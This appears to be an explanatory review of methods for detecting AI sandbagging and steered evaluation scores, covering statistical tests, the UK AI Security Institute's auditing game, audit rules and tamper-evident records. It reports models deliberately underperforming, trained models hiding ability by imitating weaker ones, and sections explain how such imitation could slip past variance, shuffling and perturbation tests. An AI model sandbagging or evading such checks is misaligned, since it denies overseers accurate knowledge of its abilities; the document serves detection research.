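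Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tested whether below-chance scores can reveal that small language models are underperforming on purpose. Three open models, each with at most about 8 billion parameters, answered 500 MMLU-Pro questions in each of four subjects. The questions had ten options, so guessing would score 10%. The prompt told the models to underperform deliberately and act like a much weaker model.

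None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored below chance, and the lowest score was 15.6%. Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini mostly ignored the instruction and repeated their earlier answers on 61% to 89% of the questions, depending on the subject. But they could avoid right answers when the task was clearer. When told to choose the option least likely to be correct, Qwen scored only 2.4% in economics. So the models didn't respond to "underperform" by finding the right answer and avoiding it.

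Cacioli suggests that larger models might do so. Experiments by Gan and colleagues support this. When they asked Claude Opus 5 for 20% of its normal ability, it scored 1.2%, which is well below chance even if every question had ten options. A below-chance test would catch such a crude attempt, but not a model that aimed just below a safety threshold of, say, 80%.

### Favourite answer positions

The third model in Cacioli's experiment, Llama-3-8B, did follow the instruction to do badly. It chose the middle options much more often regardless of which option was correct, with 31.8% of its answers on E and 26.1% on F. On physics questions whose correct answer was E, its accuracy rose by 32.7 percentage points under that instruction.

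Normalised entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its answers over the options. It is the sum of −q ln q over all ten options, divided by ln 10, where q is the share of answers on each option. The value is 1 if the model uses all ten equally and 0 if it always chooses the same one. A model that divided its answers equally between two options would score 0.30. Instructing Llama-3-8B to underperform reduced its normalised entropy from 0.977 to 0.793.

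*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* rules out the benchmark's fixed option order as the cause of the clustering by rotating each question's options by a random number of places. E received 51.2% of answers before the rotation and 49.9% after. Accuracy was 72.1% when the right answer landed on E and 4.3% when it landed on A. In this experiment, entropy fell from 0.972 to 0.681.

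The evidence is weaker for individual questions. Only 37% of answers stayed on the same letter after rotation, below the 50% threshold that Cacioli had set in advance as proof of a fixed habit. The model's overall preference for certain positions was stable, but the questions on which it chose them changed. A tester would learn more from the overall distribution than from comparing answers one by one.

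A model can cluster its answers on one option while still responding to the content of the questions. Cacioli (2026), in *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation*, gave two Llama models six instructions to do badly. An ordinary instruction to sandbag made Llama-3-8B put half of its answers on E, yet it still did better on easy questions than on hard ones. When told to work out the right answer and then avoid it, the same model chose option I 99.9% of the time, and its accuracy no longer fell with difficulty. A check for clustering and a check for sensitivity to difficulty agreed on only three of the six instructions, so one cannot replace the other.

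The vaguest instruction was the hardest to detect. It lowered Llama-3-8B's score from 38.4% to 29.9%, but both checks were consistent with a slightly weaker model. Entropy stayed at 0.922, above Cacioli's cutoff of 0.90, and the model still failed mostly the harder questions.

Cacioli acknowledges limits to these results. In the rotation experiment, only one of three models followed the instruction to sandbag. All the models were small, and all the instructions were explicit. Nobody yet knows how often other prompts, such as those that pressure a model, make its answers cluster without any sandbagging. A more capable model could also choose plausible wrong answers by their content and so show no preference for a position. The check may therefore become less useful as models improve.

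### Scores in sequence

The test in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* uses the order of the scores, which can be informative if a model can track its running total. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain payoffs. In the survival version, the game ends if the agent's total crosses a limit.

The agent here takes 50 safety tests, and each response gets a danger score between 0 and 90. It has five ways of responding, with average scores from 2.4 for the safest to 78.4 for the most dangerous. The agent values danger for its own sake, so the scores are also its rewards. If its running total reaches a safety threshold, the evaluators withdraw it and it loses all the reward it has collected. Otherwise, they release it, and it can then respond as dangerously as it likes for a fixed number of steps.

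The agent's best strategy is to sandbag. With a lenient threshold of 1,000 points, it gives its most dangerous response for the first five to ten tests and then switches to a mixture of responses that keeps it below the threshold. With a threshold of 200, it has to switch to the safest response much sooner. An agent that lacks dangerous abilities would score low throughout.

The tester compares how likely the observed sequence of scores is if the agent is sandbagging with how likely it is if the agent is incompetent. When the sandbagging strategy calls for the most dangerous response, a sandbagging agent has a 75% chance of scoring 90. An incompetent agent, which always gives the safest response, has a 1% chance. A score of 90 is therefore 75 times as likely if the agent is sandbagging, while a score of 0 there would be 95 times as likely if it is incompetent. The tester multiplies these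 ratios over the whole sequence. Unusually, the tester starts by assuming that the agent is sandbagging and rejects that assumption only if incompetence fits the scores much better.

The paper estimates the error rates from 10,000 simulated sequences of each kind and plots them for every possible cutoff. With a threshold of 500 points, the test separated the two kinds of agent almost perfectly. With a threshold of 100, it was almost useless, even if the sandbagging agent expected only 100 steps of freedom after release. A threshold that strict leaves the sandbagging agent little choice but to respond safely from the start, as the incompetent one does. It would be a poor threshold anyway, because an incompetent agent would average 120 points over 50 tests if nobody stopped it.

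The assumptions are demanding. The agent has to know the threshold, keep track of its total and follow the best strategy exactly. The tester has to know the threshold the agent has in mind, how long the agent expects to be free after release, and the probability of every score for every type of response. The simulations did not involve a language model, and they used only the most extreme kind of incompetence, so they do not show how the test would perform on an honest model with moderate abilities.

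The paper suggests letting the agent believe that the threshold is lenient and that it will have little freedom after release. The agent would then take more risks early on, and its sandbagging would be easier to recognise. This suggestion conflicts with the precaution of giving the model each task in a fresh conversation, because that precaution removes the running total that the test relies on.

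## False alarms and what a flag justifies

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues set their person-fit cutoff to flag one honest model in ten. Every statistical test for steering flags some honest results, and if steering is rare, most flags will be false alarms.

### How many flags are right

Suppose developers publish 10,000 evaluation reports and steer the scores in 1 out of every 200. A test with an 80% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would flag 40 of the 50 steered reports and about 498 of the other 9,950. Only 40 of the 538 flagged reports, or about 7%, would be steered.

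The chance that a flag is right depends on how many reports developers steered, so a 5% false-alarm rate does not by itself mean that a flag is 95% likely to be right. If developers steered half of all reports, roughly 95% of flags would be right. If they steered 1 in 20, about 46% would be. Nobody has measured the true rate for AI evaluations, so both of these rates are only illustrations.

A stricter cutoff removes most of the false alarms but also misses more steering. The table shows results for the own-mean test on the same 10,000 reports, assuming that steering halves the standard deviation. This test compares the spread of a model's scores with the baseline variance.

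| Runs per report | False-alarm rate | Steered reports flagged, out of 50 | Honest reports flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 43 | 498 | 8% |
| 10 | 1% | 25 | 100 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 7 | 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 35 | 10 | 78% |

With ten runs, the strictest cutoff misses 43 of the 50 steered reports, and most of its flags are still false alarms. Doubling the number of runs helps much more than tightening the cutoff.

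Another option is to repeat the test on new runs of the flagged models. If the original test flags 40 steered and 498 honest reports, an equally good second test would flag 32 of the steered reports and 25 of the honest ones, so 56% of the remaining flags would be right. A third test would raise the figure to 95%. But this works only if the false alarms come from chance, because a mistaken baseline would produce the same false alarm every time. New runs would also wrongly clear a developer who had steered the published scores by choosing among finished runs, because the new scores would vary normally.

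### Many tests and movable targets

A tester who checks 20 models on ten benchmarks carries out 200 tests. At a 5% false-alarm rate, about ten would flag honest scores. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the cutoff by the number of tests. This lowers each test's false-alarm rate to 0.025% and keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%. However, a ten-run test with that cutoff detects a halved standard deviation only about 5% of the time. A tester who only wants a shortlist for further checks can keep the 5% cutoff, provided anyone who sees the shortlist is told it came from 200 tests.

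Testing a score against several targets also raises the false-alarm rate. Suppose an honest score is equally likely to fall anywhere in a 10-point range, and a tester calls it suspicious if it is within 0.2 points of any target. The false-alarm rate is 4% with one target and can reach 32% with eight.

The tester may also pick the target by looking at where the scores cluster. With five runs, a target test that should flag 5% of honest results would then flag about 11%.

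The baseline needs the same protection. If the baseline standard deviation is 20% too high, a ten-run test meant to flag 5% of honest results flags 15%. If the tester uses the naive binomial variance when the correct variance is half as large, the test flags about a third of honest results. Running the model 20 times instead of ten raises that to 62%, because more runs make the mismatch easier to detect. A stricter cutoff helps only partly. With ten runs and the same binomial baseline, a test meant to flag 0.1% of honest results flags 1.4%.

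A tester who tries several plausible baselines after seeing the results will probably find one that makes the scores look suspicious. The tester can guard against this by writing down the benchmark, the number of runs, the source of the baseline, any target and the cutoff before looking at the results. If the tester notices a pattern only afterwards, they should look for it in other data.

### Innocent causes in the testing process

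A test can correctly flag scores as varying too little even when nobody manipulated them. Ordinary faults in the software or in record-keeping can also reduce the variance.

Testing software often saves a model's answers to avoid paying for the same request twice. If a tester forgets to turn this off, later runs partly repeat the first. Suppose the software reuses the answers to three-quarters of the questions on a 500-question benchmark. If those questions are as unpredictable as the rest, the variance falls to a quarter of the baseline and the standard deviation halves, the same effect as the steering in the table. The model provider's record of requests would distinguish the two, because reuse would leave only 125 new requests for each later run.

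When runs reuse a seed, the request log still looks normal because the model generates every answer again. The settings file for each run should list the seed, and the full text of the answers shows whether the seed had any effect. Matching scores on individual questions are much weaker evidence, because a consistent model can get the same questions right every time in different words.

Seeds can also control which questions the software selects. If the tester expects new questions in each run but a reused seed selects the same 500, a ten-run test would flag a typical honest model about a third of the time. A list of the questions in each run would reveal the mistake.

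Averages reported as single runs also vary less than single runs should. GRIM can sometimes detect the mislabelling from the published scores alone, but the individual score for every run would show conclusively whether the published scores are averages.

Someone compiling a results table may paste one model's row over another's. If two models are equally good and each has a standard deviation of 1.6 points, they will tie exactly on a 500-question benchmark about 3.5% of the time. The chance that they tie on all of eight such benchmarks is about two in a trillion. The saved results for each model would show which row is wrong.

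Restarting failed runs until they finish is the innocent cause that is hardest to distinguish from steering. Long agent runs often crash, and restarting them does no harm if the crashes are unrelated to performance. But a struggling agent may take more steps and run out of time. If the worst quarter of runs never finish, the variance of the rest falls to about 53% of the baseline, and their average rises by 0.4 standard deviations.

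The published scores would look the same if the developer had discarded those runs on purpose. To find out whether it did, an investigator needs a list of every run started and the reason each one stopped. A list from the company that supplied the computing power would be more convincing than one from the developer, which could have deleted entries.

These faults still call for a correction. Ten runs that repeat the same answers contain no more information than one, so error bars calculated from ten would be far too small.

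### How suspicions became findings in psychology

The psychologists Lawrence Sanna and Dirk Smeesters came under suspicion because groups in their experiments had standard deviations or averages that were too similar. Simonsohn acknowledged that he had tested for this similarity only after noticing it, so he looked for the same pattern elsewhere.

Other researchers who had run experiments like Sanna's reported much more varied standard deviations. But an earlier article by Sanna and colleagues had standard deviations so similar that chance would produce them less than once in 58 billion attempts. Simonsohn also checked the first few papers from a recent issue of a psychology journal. Standard deviations differed by a quarter of a standard error or less in only four of their 39 sets, compared with all 17 of Sanna's. Two more articles by Smeesters also had averages that were too similar, with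 p-values of .00011 and .0023.

Both researchers supplied raw data, which allowed Simonsohn to rule out errors in the published figures. The data also contained new anomalies. In Smeesters's general knowledge test, too few people in each group shared the same score. Scores were this evenly spread in only 21 of 100,000 simulations. This evidence was largely separate from the similarity of the averages, because simulations with unusually even scores were only slightly more likely to have unusually similar averages. None of the 100,000 had both to the degree seen in the real data.

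Simonsohn tested another of Smeesters's studies in a way that did not rely on low variance. Smeesters had asked people how much they would pay for each of two nearly identical T-shirts. People who offer more for one should usually offer more for the other. The correlation was 0.80 when Simonsohn repeated the study, but −0.67 in Smeesters's data.

Smeesters told a university committee that he might have coded two of the knowledge questions wrongly. He also suggested that people who got one difficult question right might always have got another one right. Simonsohn reasoned that wrong coding adds noise, which makes averages less similar. Linked answers would make more people share the same score, but the data had too few who did. His simulations also drew from the raw data, so they already included any miscoding or linked answers.

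Both researchers resigned after their institutions investigated, and according to a summary of Simonsohn's published article, journals retracted both papers. The raw data was essential to these outcomes. In a third case, Simonsohn thought fraud was almost certain but had no raw data, and nobody acted on his suspicion. When he asked other researchers for data, the most common reply was that they no longer had it.

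Simonsohn also found a few papers that looked fabricated, although other work by the same authors did not. This could be a coincidence, or a research assistant could have tampered with the data. Similarly, an employee or contractor may have altered a score without the AI developer's leaders knowing.

Because a false accusation does serious harm, Simonsohn recommends contacting authors privately, giving them plenty of time to respond and offering to discuss the evidence with a statistically skilled adviser they trust. He advises anyone who still has doubts to report those doubts discreetly, and only to the body responsible for investigating. An evaluator could treat an AI developer the same way, although a developer about to release a dangerous model should not get unlimited time.

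### Inconsistency as evidence of fraud

Heathers writes that forensic metascience is meant to "modify trust by evaluating research consistency" and is "not designed to 'find fraud'". Motulsky, in *Book Review*, praises Heathers's advice on triage, or deciding which papers deserve a closer look. On Heathers's view, a flag is a reason to trust a result less until someone explains the flag, whatever the cause.

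Simonsohn goes further. The subtitle of *Just post it* describes the fabrication as "detected by statistics alone", and he was nearly certain about the third case without seeing the raw data. He reasons that invented data tend to be too regular and honest samples rarely are, so a sufficiently improbable pattern is evidence of fabrication.

A tiny p-value rules out only luck. Suppose that among 10,000 AI evaluation reports, 50 have steered scores and another 100 have a reused seed or saved answers, and that both problems produce nearly identical scores. If a report's scores agree so closely that chance would produce such agreement only once in a billion times, luck is no longer a plausible explanation, but the probability of steering is still only one in three. An even smaller p-value would not change that probability, because the remaining uncertainty is about which of the two problems occurred.

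To raise the probability of steering above one in three, an investigator needs evidence that distinguishes steering from an innocent fault. The T-shirt correlations did this because a mistake in marking a knowledge test could not explain them. For AI scores, the records of requests and seeds would provide such evidence.

People who share Heathers's caution and people who treat improbability as evidence disagree mostly about what to say before anyone has seen the records. The cautious can accept a finding of misconduct once records have ruled out the innocent explanations. Those who treat improbability as evidence should withdraw the accusation if an innocent process predicts the same pattern, which is the standard Simonsohn applied to Smeesters's explanations. Neither view requires a regulator to rely on the flagged score in the meantime.

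### What a flag should trigger

Samsa (2024), in *Fabrication in a study about honesty*, describes forensic statistics as a sequence of checks on the raw data, the file researchers prepared from them, and the analysis. For an AI evaluation, the raw data are the question-level logs, which should contain the model's full answer to every question in every run, along with the mark, the time and the settings. An investigator can mark the answers again, recalculate the score and look for the faults described above. This step also takes the least compute, because nobody has to run the model.

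Samsa had no outside source to compare with the raw data of one retracted study, so had to judge whether the data were plausible and internally consistent. AI evaluators can do better because an outside party can rerun the same model version on the same questions with the same settings. With twenty runs, a test would detect a halved standard deviation about 70% of the time, even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

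If the outside party's scores also agree too closely, judged against a baseline from its own logs, the cause is probably in the model or in software that both parties used. If the scores vary as much as expected, the cause was probably specific to the developer's runs, such as a reused seed or a choice among results. A developer that chose among its runs will usually have a higher average score than the outside party, or a lower one if it was trying to stay below a safety threshold.

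The outside party should then draw new questions at random from a large pool and put each one in a fresh conversation, which removes any dispute over the baseline. New questions also test the score itself, because a model that a developer adjusted until it scored 79% on one set of questions may score quite differently on another.

### What outside auditors can see

Anyone who can buy access to a model can run it on a public benchmark, but only the developer can release the original logs. Current audit arrangements do not clearly give anyone else a right to them.

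The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the six companies that signed it have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by January 31, 2027. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, and its list of commitments does not mention access to evaluation records.

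Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says the accord also leaves open who may act as an auditor and what counts as independence. Desai argues that auditors need enough evidence and the freedom to report unwelcome findings. Desai's company sells such audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the gap still matters because a developer could meet its commitment by hiring a firm to check whether a safety team exists, without letting that firm see any model answers.

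Illinois has gone further by requiring large developers, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance and internal controls (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor must have access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result.

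Question-level logs may or may not count as "reasonably necessary." The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does not mention them, but it requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and forbids materially false statements about that risk. Since the audit covers these duties, an auditor has a good argument for seeing the logs behind a published score. A developer could answer that the auditor's job is to check procedures, not recalculate results. The audit provisions also do not require developers to keep the logs, so they may be gone by the time an auditor asks.

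Even an auditor who gets the logs may not be able to share them. The same text lets developers forbid copying and require auditors to read the material on the premises. An auditor could calculate a baseline variance there, since the calculation needs only the marks for each question, but outsiders could not check it. The state receives a redacted copy of the audit report, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to an unredacted one.

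The audit provisions give the auditor a right to materials but do not mention fresh runs of the model. This hardly matters for a public benchmark, but some tests of dangerous capabilities use private questions and versions of a model that the public can't buy, such as the version without safety training that Anthropic used for several virology scores. Unless a developer agrees to provide such a version, nobody outside the company can repeat the test.

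## What a model or developer that knows the tests can hide

An auditor with complete logs and unlimited fresh runs can still miss steering if the steered results look exactly like honest ones. A model can try to lower its score by answering as a weaker model would, and a developer can invent records that copy the patterns in real ones.

### The limit on any statistical test

Suppose a statistical test flags 5% of honest results. If a steered model produces every possible set of results exactly as often as an honest model would, the test will also flag 5% of the steered model's results. More runs or a better statistic would not make the steering easier to detect.

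Imitation is seldom that exact. The total variation distance, d, measures how far apart two processes are. To find it, one looks for the set of results on which their probabilities differ most, and d is that difference. For every test,

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + d

Over several independent runs, the distance is at most the sum of the single-run distances. If d is 0.01 for one run, it is at most 0.1 for ten, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects the steering at most 15% of the time. More runs make imperfect imitation easier to detect, but the improvement is slow. If steering makes the standard deviation of the scores 10% lower than it would otherwise be, a left-tail test needs nearly 300 runs to detect the steering 80% of the time.

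The limit also depends on which results the tester examines. On fresh questions, a model that gets a fixed half of the pool wrong can pass a test on its total scores but fail a test on its individual answers.

A model that answers as a weaker model would, errors included, passes both kinds of test. If it matches the weaker model's chance of success on each question and answers each one independently, its scores have the same variance as the weaker model's, and its mistakes fall on the questions the weaker model tends to get wrong. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues saw something similar when person-fit missed most of the models that were extra cautious on every request.

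### What convincing imitation requires

The model first has to know which questions a weaker model would fail. Most of the evidence on this comes from education research, where test designers want models to stand in for students. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) told 21 models to answer exam questions as a weak student. The instruction usually changed a model's accuracy by less than a percentage point. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 93.9% on medical licensing questions, and GPT-4.1's rose from 88.8% to 91.5% on SAT reading and writing. In a similar experiment in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026), models answered as pupils in different school grades, and some did no better when posing as pupils in higher grades.

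Those models date from 2025 or earlier. In experiments by Gan and colleagues, GPT-5.6's score fell to 32% when it was told to answer as a beginner, so some newer models can suppress what they know. But a low score does not by itself mean that a model makes the same errors as a real beginner.

Models were also poor at predicting their own errors. Li and colleagues had each model rate the difficulty of every question. On average, a question the model had failed was rated harder than one it had answered correctly only 56% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. GPT-5 did best, at 67%.

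Someone who has the answers may find it easier to predict another model's errors. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) used questions that depend on a special definition, such as a contract's unusual use of a word. A small open model given the answer key could rank the questions by how likely larger models were to get them wrong. A developer usually has the answer key to a public benchmark, while a model taking the test has only its own answers.

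A careful tester will also look at which wrong answers the model gives. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), researchers had open models play students taking maths tests. The simulated results predicted quite well how hard each question was for real students, but the most common wrong answer matched that of real students on only 31% to 47% of questions. Models that were weaker at maths generally simulated students more realistically. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the models' mistakes differed more from those of real students on harder problems.

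A stronger model imitating a weaker one also has to keep up the imitation across rewordings and separate conversations. Suppose the weaker model has a 90% chance of answering each of 50 questions correctly and a 10% chance on each of another 50. If a tester asks every question twice, in different words that don't affect its difficulty, about 18 outcomes will change between right and wrong. A stronger model with an independent 50% chance of deliberately answering wrong each time would have the same average score, but about 50 of its outcomes would change. To avoid this, the model has to treat both versions of a question consistently, without remembering the first when it sees the second.

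All the education studies relied on instructions. Li and colleagues point out that they did not train models on real students' errors, which might work better.

### The auditing game

Training worked better in a contest that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 (Taylor, Black and colleagues, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). One team prepared five models. It trained two of them, Cedar and Oak, to hide some of their ability by imitating a weaker model, and the other three were harmless. A second team had to find out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

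In the first phase, the second team had 160 person-hours but could not train the models. It read transcripts, tried different prompts and looked for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly. The team thought Cedar was probably honest and called it the only model fit to deploy, but estimated a more than 90% chance that each of the three harmless models was sandbagging. Those estimates are probably inflated, because the team could win only by giving extreme ones.

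Cedar reproduced the way the weaker model went wrong without copying it answer for answer. On a question about counting musical instruments, Cedar said 8 and the weaker model said 6, when the correct answer was 11. The team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts.

Harmless quirks caused many of the false alarms. The first team had trained one harmless model to overuse double negatives and another to switch languages while reasoning. The double negatives set off the detectors for deception in a model's internal activity. The third harmless model, Yew, was a copy of the second team's trusted reference model with extra layers that did nothing. The second team still put the chance that Yew was sandbagging at 95%, partly because it expected a larger model to do better.

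In another false alarm, an automated agent reading the transcripts noticed that a harmless model had scored 49.9% on GPQA Diamond. The agent called this "almost exactly 50%" and suggested that the model had calibrated its performance to avoid suspicion. But a single score near a round number is very weak evidence of this, because if honest scores are spread evenly, one in ten falls within half a percentage point of a multiple of 10%.

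In the second phase, the team could train the models on correct answers from a stronger model. One demonstration per test was enough to restore Cedar's full performance. The team ran out of time to try this on the hacking challenges where Oak was sandbagging, but a later attempt raised Oak's score there by 35 points. Oak had been hiding only about 13 points, so the rise overstated the hidden ability. Demonstrations from other tests did not help with Oak.

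Training was less useful for deciding which models had been sandbagging, because harmless models sometimes improved too. One gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond. The team classified two of the five models correctly in this phase.

Asking the models directly was no more reliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes asking the models from the game and ordinary models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. In three of its answers, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the ordinary model the first team had used to make Cedar and Oak, wrongly admitted to sandbagging.

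Taylor and colleagues studied ten detection methods, none of which tested variance, so the game does not show how well a variance test would have worked. But to the extent that Cedar matched the weaker model's chance of success on each question, its scores would also have had the weaker model's variance, and a left-tail test would not have flagged them.

The test models may differ from real sandbagging models. Cedar and Oak had learned directly when and how to underperform, so they did not have to reason about it. According to the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, a genuinely deceptive model would probably have to reason about it, which could make it easier to catch. Taylor and colleagues add that such a model might also resist training, so demonstrations might not restore its performance as easily. The contest cannot give reliable detection rates because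 it had one team of detectives and ten models, five of them simpler ones from a practice game.

### Invented records and random checks

A developer could also invent the records behind a score. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an outsider can tell real training records from fabricated ones. The records contain summary statistics for each step of training, such as how much the model changed. In the fabricated runs, the trainer had skipped part of the work and filled the gap with data based on genuine statistics.

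When statistical detectors compared a fabricated record with an honest one, they rated the fabricated one as more suspicious at most 56% of the time, where chance would give 50%. They could detect some other kinds of cheating, such as training on corrupted data. They missed the fabricated records because the trainer had created the invented part by copying genuine statistics from earlier in the same run and adding a little random noise.

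Recomputing parts of the training worked much better. During training, the trainer publishes cryptographic fingerprints of the model's saved states, which makes later changes detectable. The verifier then picks k short segments at random, repeats the training steps from the saved states and checks whether the results match. If the trainer invented a share s of the segments, each pick lands on a genuine one with a probability of at most 1 − s, so

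chance of passing ≤ (1 − s)^k

If 10% of the segments are invented and the verifier checks ten, the chance of passing is at most 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Checking 29 segments reduces it to under 5%. If 30% are invented, ten checks reduce it to 3%.

In the experiments, 31% to 49% of runs in which 10% of the segments were invented passed ten checks, depending on the type of model. In all but one of the passes behind the 49% figure, the verifier had happened to draw only genuine segments. In the other, it drew an invented segment, but the trainer had computed most of that segment before stopping, and the result was close enough to pass. The check has to allow small differences because graphics chips do not always repeat a calculation exactly.

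The bound holds only if the trainer commits to the whole run before learning which segments the verifier will check. Otherwise, the trainer could invent everything after the last check without being caught. Nguyen and colleagues did not test forgers who design their records to survive recomputation. Their models had at most about 500,000 parameters, far fewer than a modern language model. Checking ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds, but the whole procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model, mainly because the verifier trains a reference model.

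An auditor could check benchmark answers in a similar way by rerunning randomly chosen questions, but a small change to a score would be hard to find. Raising a score by 2 points on a 500-question benchmark requires altering only ten answers. An auditor who reran 29 questions would miss all ten about 55% of the time, and would need to rerun about 130 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. These figures assume that a rerun reproduces the original answer, which even temperature zero does not guarantee.

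### Tamper-evident records

Recomputation cannot expose a developer that ran a benchmark ten times and published the best result, because every answer in that run is genuine. An auditor also needs to know how many times the developer ran the benchmark.

Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, propose records that would show how many runs a researcher made. A program on the researcher's computer records each run's code, output and hardware use. It condenses this record into a short digital fingerprint, which an independent service signs with a key that the researcher never holds. Any later change to the record makes the signature invalid. The service also logs every run when it ends, including failed and interrupted ones, so the final record shows the total number of runs and how many the researcher kept.

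The researcher can still get around this by making extra runs without the program. Someone who controls the computer's operating system can feed the program false information, and a thief who steals the signing key can certify anything. Keita and Homan accept these limits but argue that the records still make cheating harder. A researcher can now invent a result with a text editor, but with signed records they would have to run real computations or tamper with the operating system.

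Researchers have little extra work, because they only need to make a short addition to the usual command. Whoever runs the service has more work, because they have to protect its keys, store records and submit to audits. A single service would also have a lot of power over which results people believe, so Keita and Homan want several independent ones. They estimate that conferences would need three to eight years to make the records compulsory. While the records are optional, a researcher with something to hide can decline to use them.

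AI companies may not want to disclose details of their hardware, so the proposal includes a basic version that omits them, though this would give an auditor less evidence that the computation took place. Hardware activity can also be uninformative for short evaluations. In one signed record of a 1.8-second evaluation, the software reported too little data to reach a conclusion. Evaluations that query a model on someone else's servers would probably have the same problem, because little of the computation happens on the observed machine.

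Signed records also do nothing about a model that sandbags. They would show accurately that it got a low score.

### Disturbing the game

A tester can look for steering by interfering with the test and seeing whether the model compensates. The writer Gwern proposed this in 2024 in the comments on the forum post *An introduction to AI sandbagging*. His example was a chess program that could play at a rating of 3000 but aims for 1500. The tester occasionally replaces one of its moves with a random one. The program then plays better to make up for the lost ground, so its rating holds steady until the interference becomes too great. A program whose full strength is 1500 has no ability in reserve, so its rating falls at once.

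Gwern argued that to pass, the program would have to predict correctly how much the same interference would hurt an honest player. If the interference would lower an honest player's rating from 1500 to 1300, the program would have to weaken its own play by the same 200 points.

The test checks for the offsetting that a running count produces, but the tester creates the deviation instead of waiting for one to occur by chance. It could therefore work on a benchmark whose questions share one conversation. Suppose a model aims for 250 right answers out of 500, and the tester replaces 50 of its answers, chosen at random, with wrong ones that the model can see. An honest model with a 50% chance on each question would finish with about 225 right answers. A model that compensated for the loss would finish with 250, about 2.4 standard deviations higher. An honest model would score that high in only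 about 1 in 100 runs.

Another commenter replied that the program can choose each move as a 1500 player would in that position, even after a random blunder. Its rating will then fall by about as much as an honest player's, without the program needing to know that amount. A further reply added that consistent play is the more sensible way to sandbag, and that interference too subtle for the model to notice might have too little effect to be useful. Gwern's test can therefore catch a model that aims for a final result, but not one that consistently imitates a weaker player.

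The same discussion included a proposal to add noise to the model's internal calculations, in the hope that this would disrupt the sandbagging before it disrupted the underlying ability. Taylor and colleagues tried a version of this after their game. At the best noise level, accuracy was on average 9% higher than normal on tasks where the models were sandbagging, but also 4% higher on tasks where they were not. Picking the best of several noisy results raises accuracy by luck, and the difference was too inconsistent to identify the sandbagging models reliably.

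### What the evaluator can control

Random choices are most useful when the evaluator makes them after the developer or model has committed to its behaviour. SciCheck's draws and the shuffling of answer options both work this way, and shuffling exposed the small model that favoured certain positions. Shuffling carried little risk of a false alarm in that experiment, because it changed the three models' accuracy by less than a percentage point when they answered honestly. But *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* warns that a model could escape detection by imitating both an honest model's accuracy and its spread of answers.

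Fresh, unpublished questions prevent a developer from preparing a list of questions to fail. The model then has to judge what a weaker model would get wrong, which Li and colleagues found hard for models given only instructions. Fresh questions give less protection if training has made the model imitate a weaker one automatically. Cedar underperformed on the tests even though its training included none of their questions.

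Putting each question in a separate conversation stops the model from keeping a count, so it is much harder for the model to land just below a threshold. On 500 fresh questions, a score near 80% has a standard deviation of almost 2 points. To stay below 80% in 99 runs out of 100, a model therefore needs an expected score of about 75.5%. An evaluator could respond by treating any score above 75% as crossing the threshold, but this would impose safeguards on some honest models that don't need them. The sandbagging model could lower its expected score further, but its result would then be harder to reconcile with its results on related benchmarks.

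Evaluators have less control when they cannot train the model or see its internal activity. The AI Security Institute notes that its more promising methods need deeper access than outside testers often get. Training on demonstrations also requires correct answers, which are hard to produce for open-ended work such as research.

Comparing test results with ordinary use requires less access. *An introduction to AI sandbagging* likens sandbagging to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company fitted millions of diesel cars with devices that reduced emissions only during official tests. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which measurements on the road could reveal even though the test readings did not. An AI developer that hides a model's ability only during tests could be caught in the same way whenever customers can use the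 model for similar tasks.
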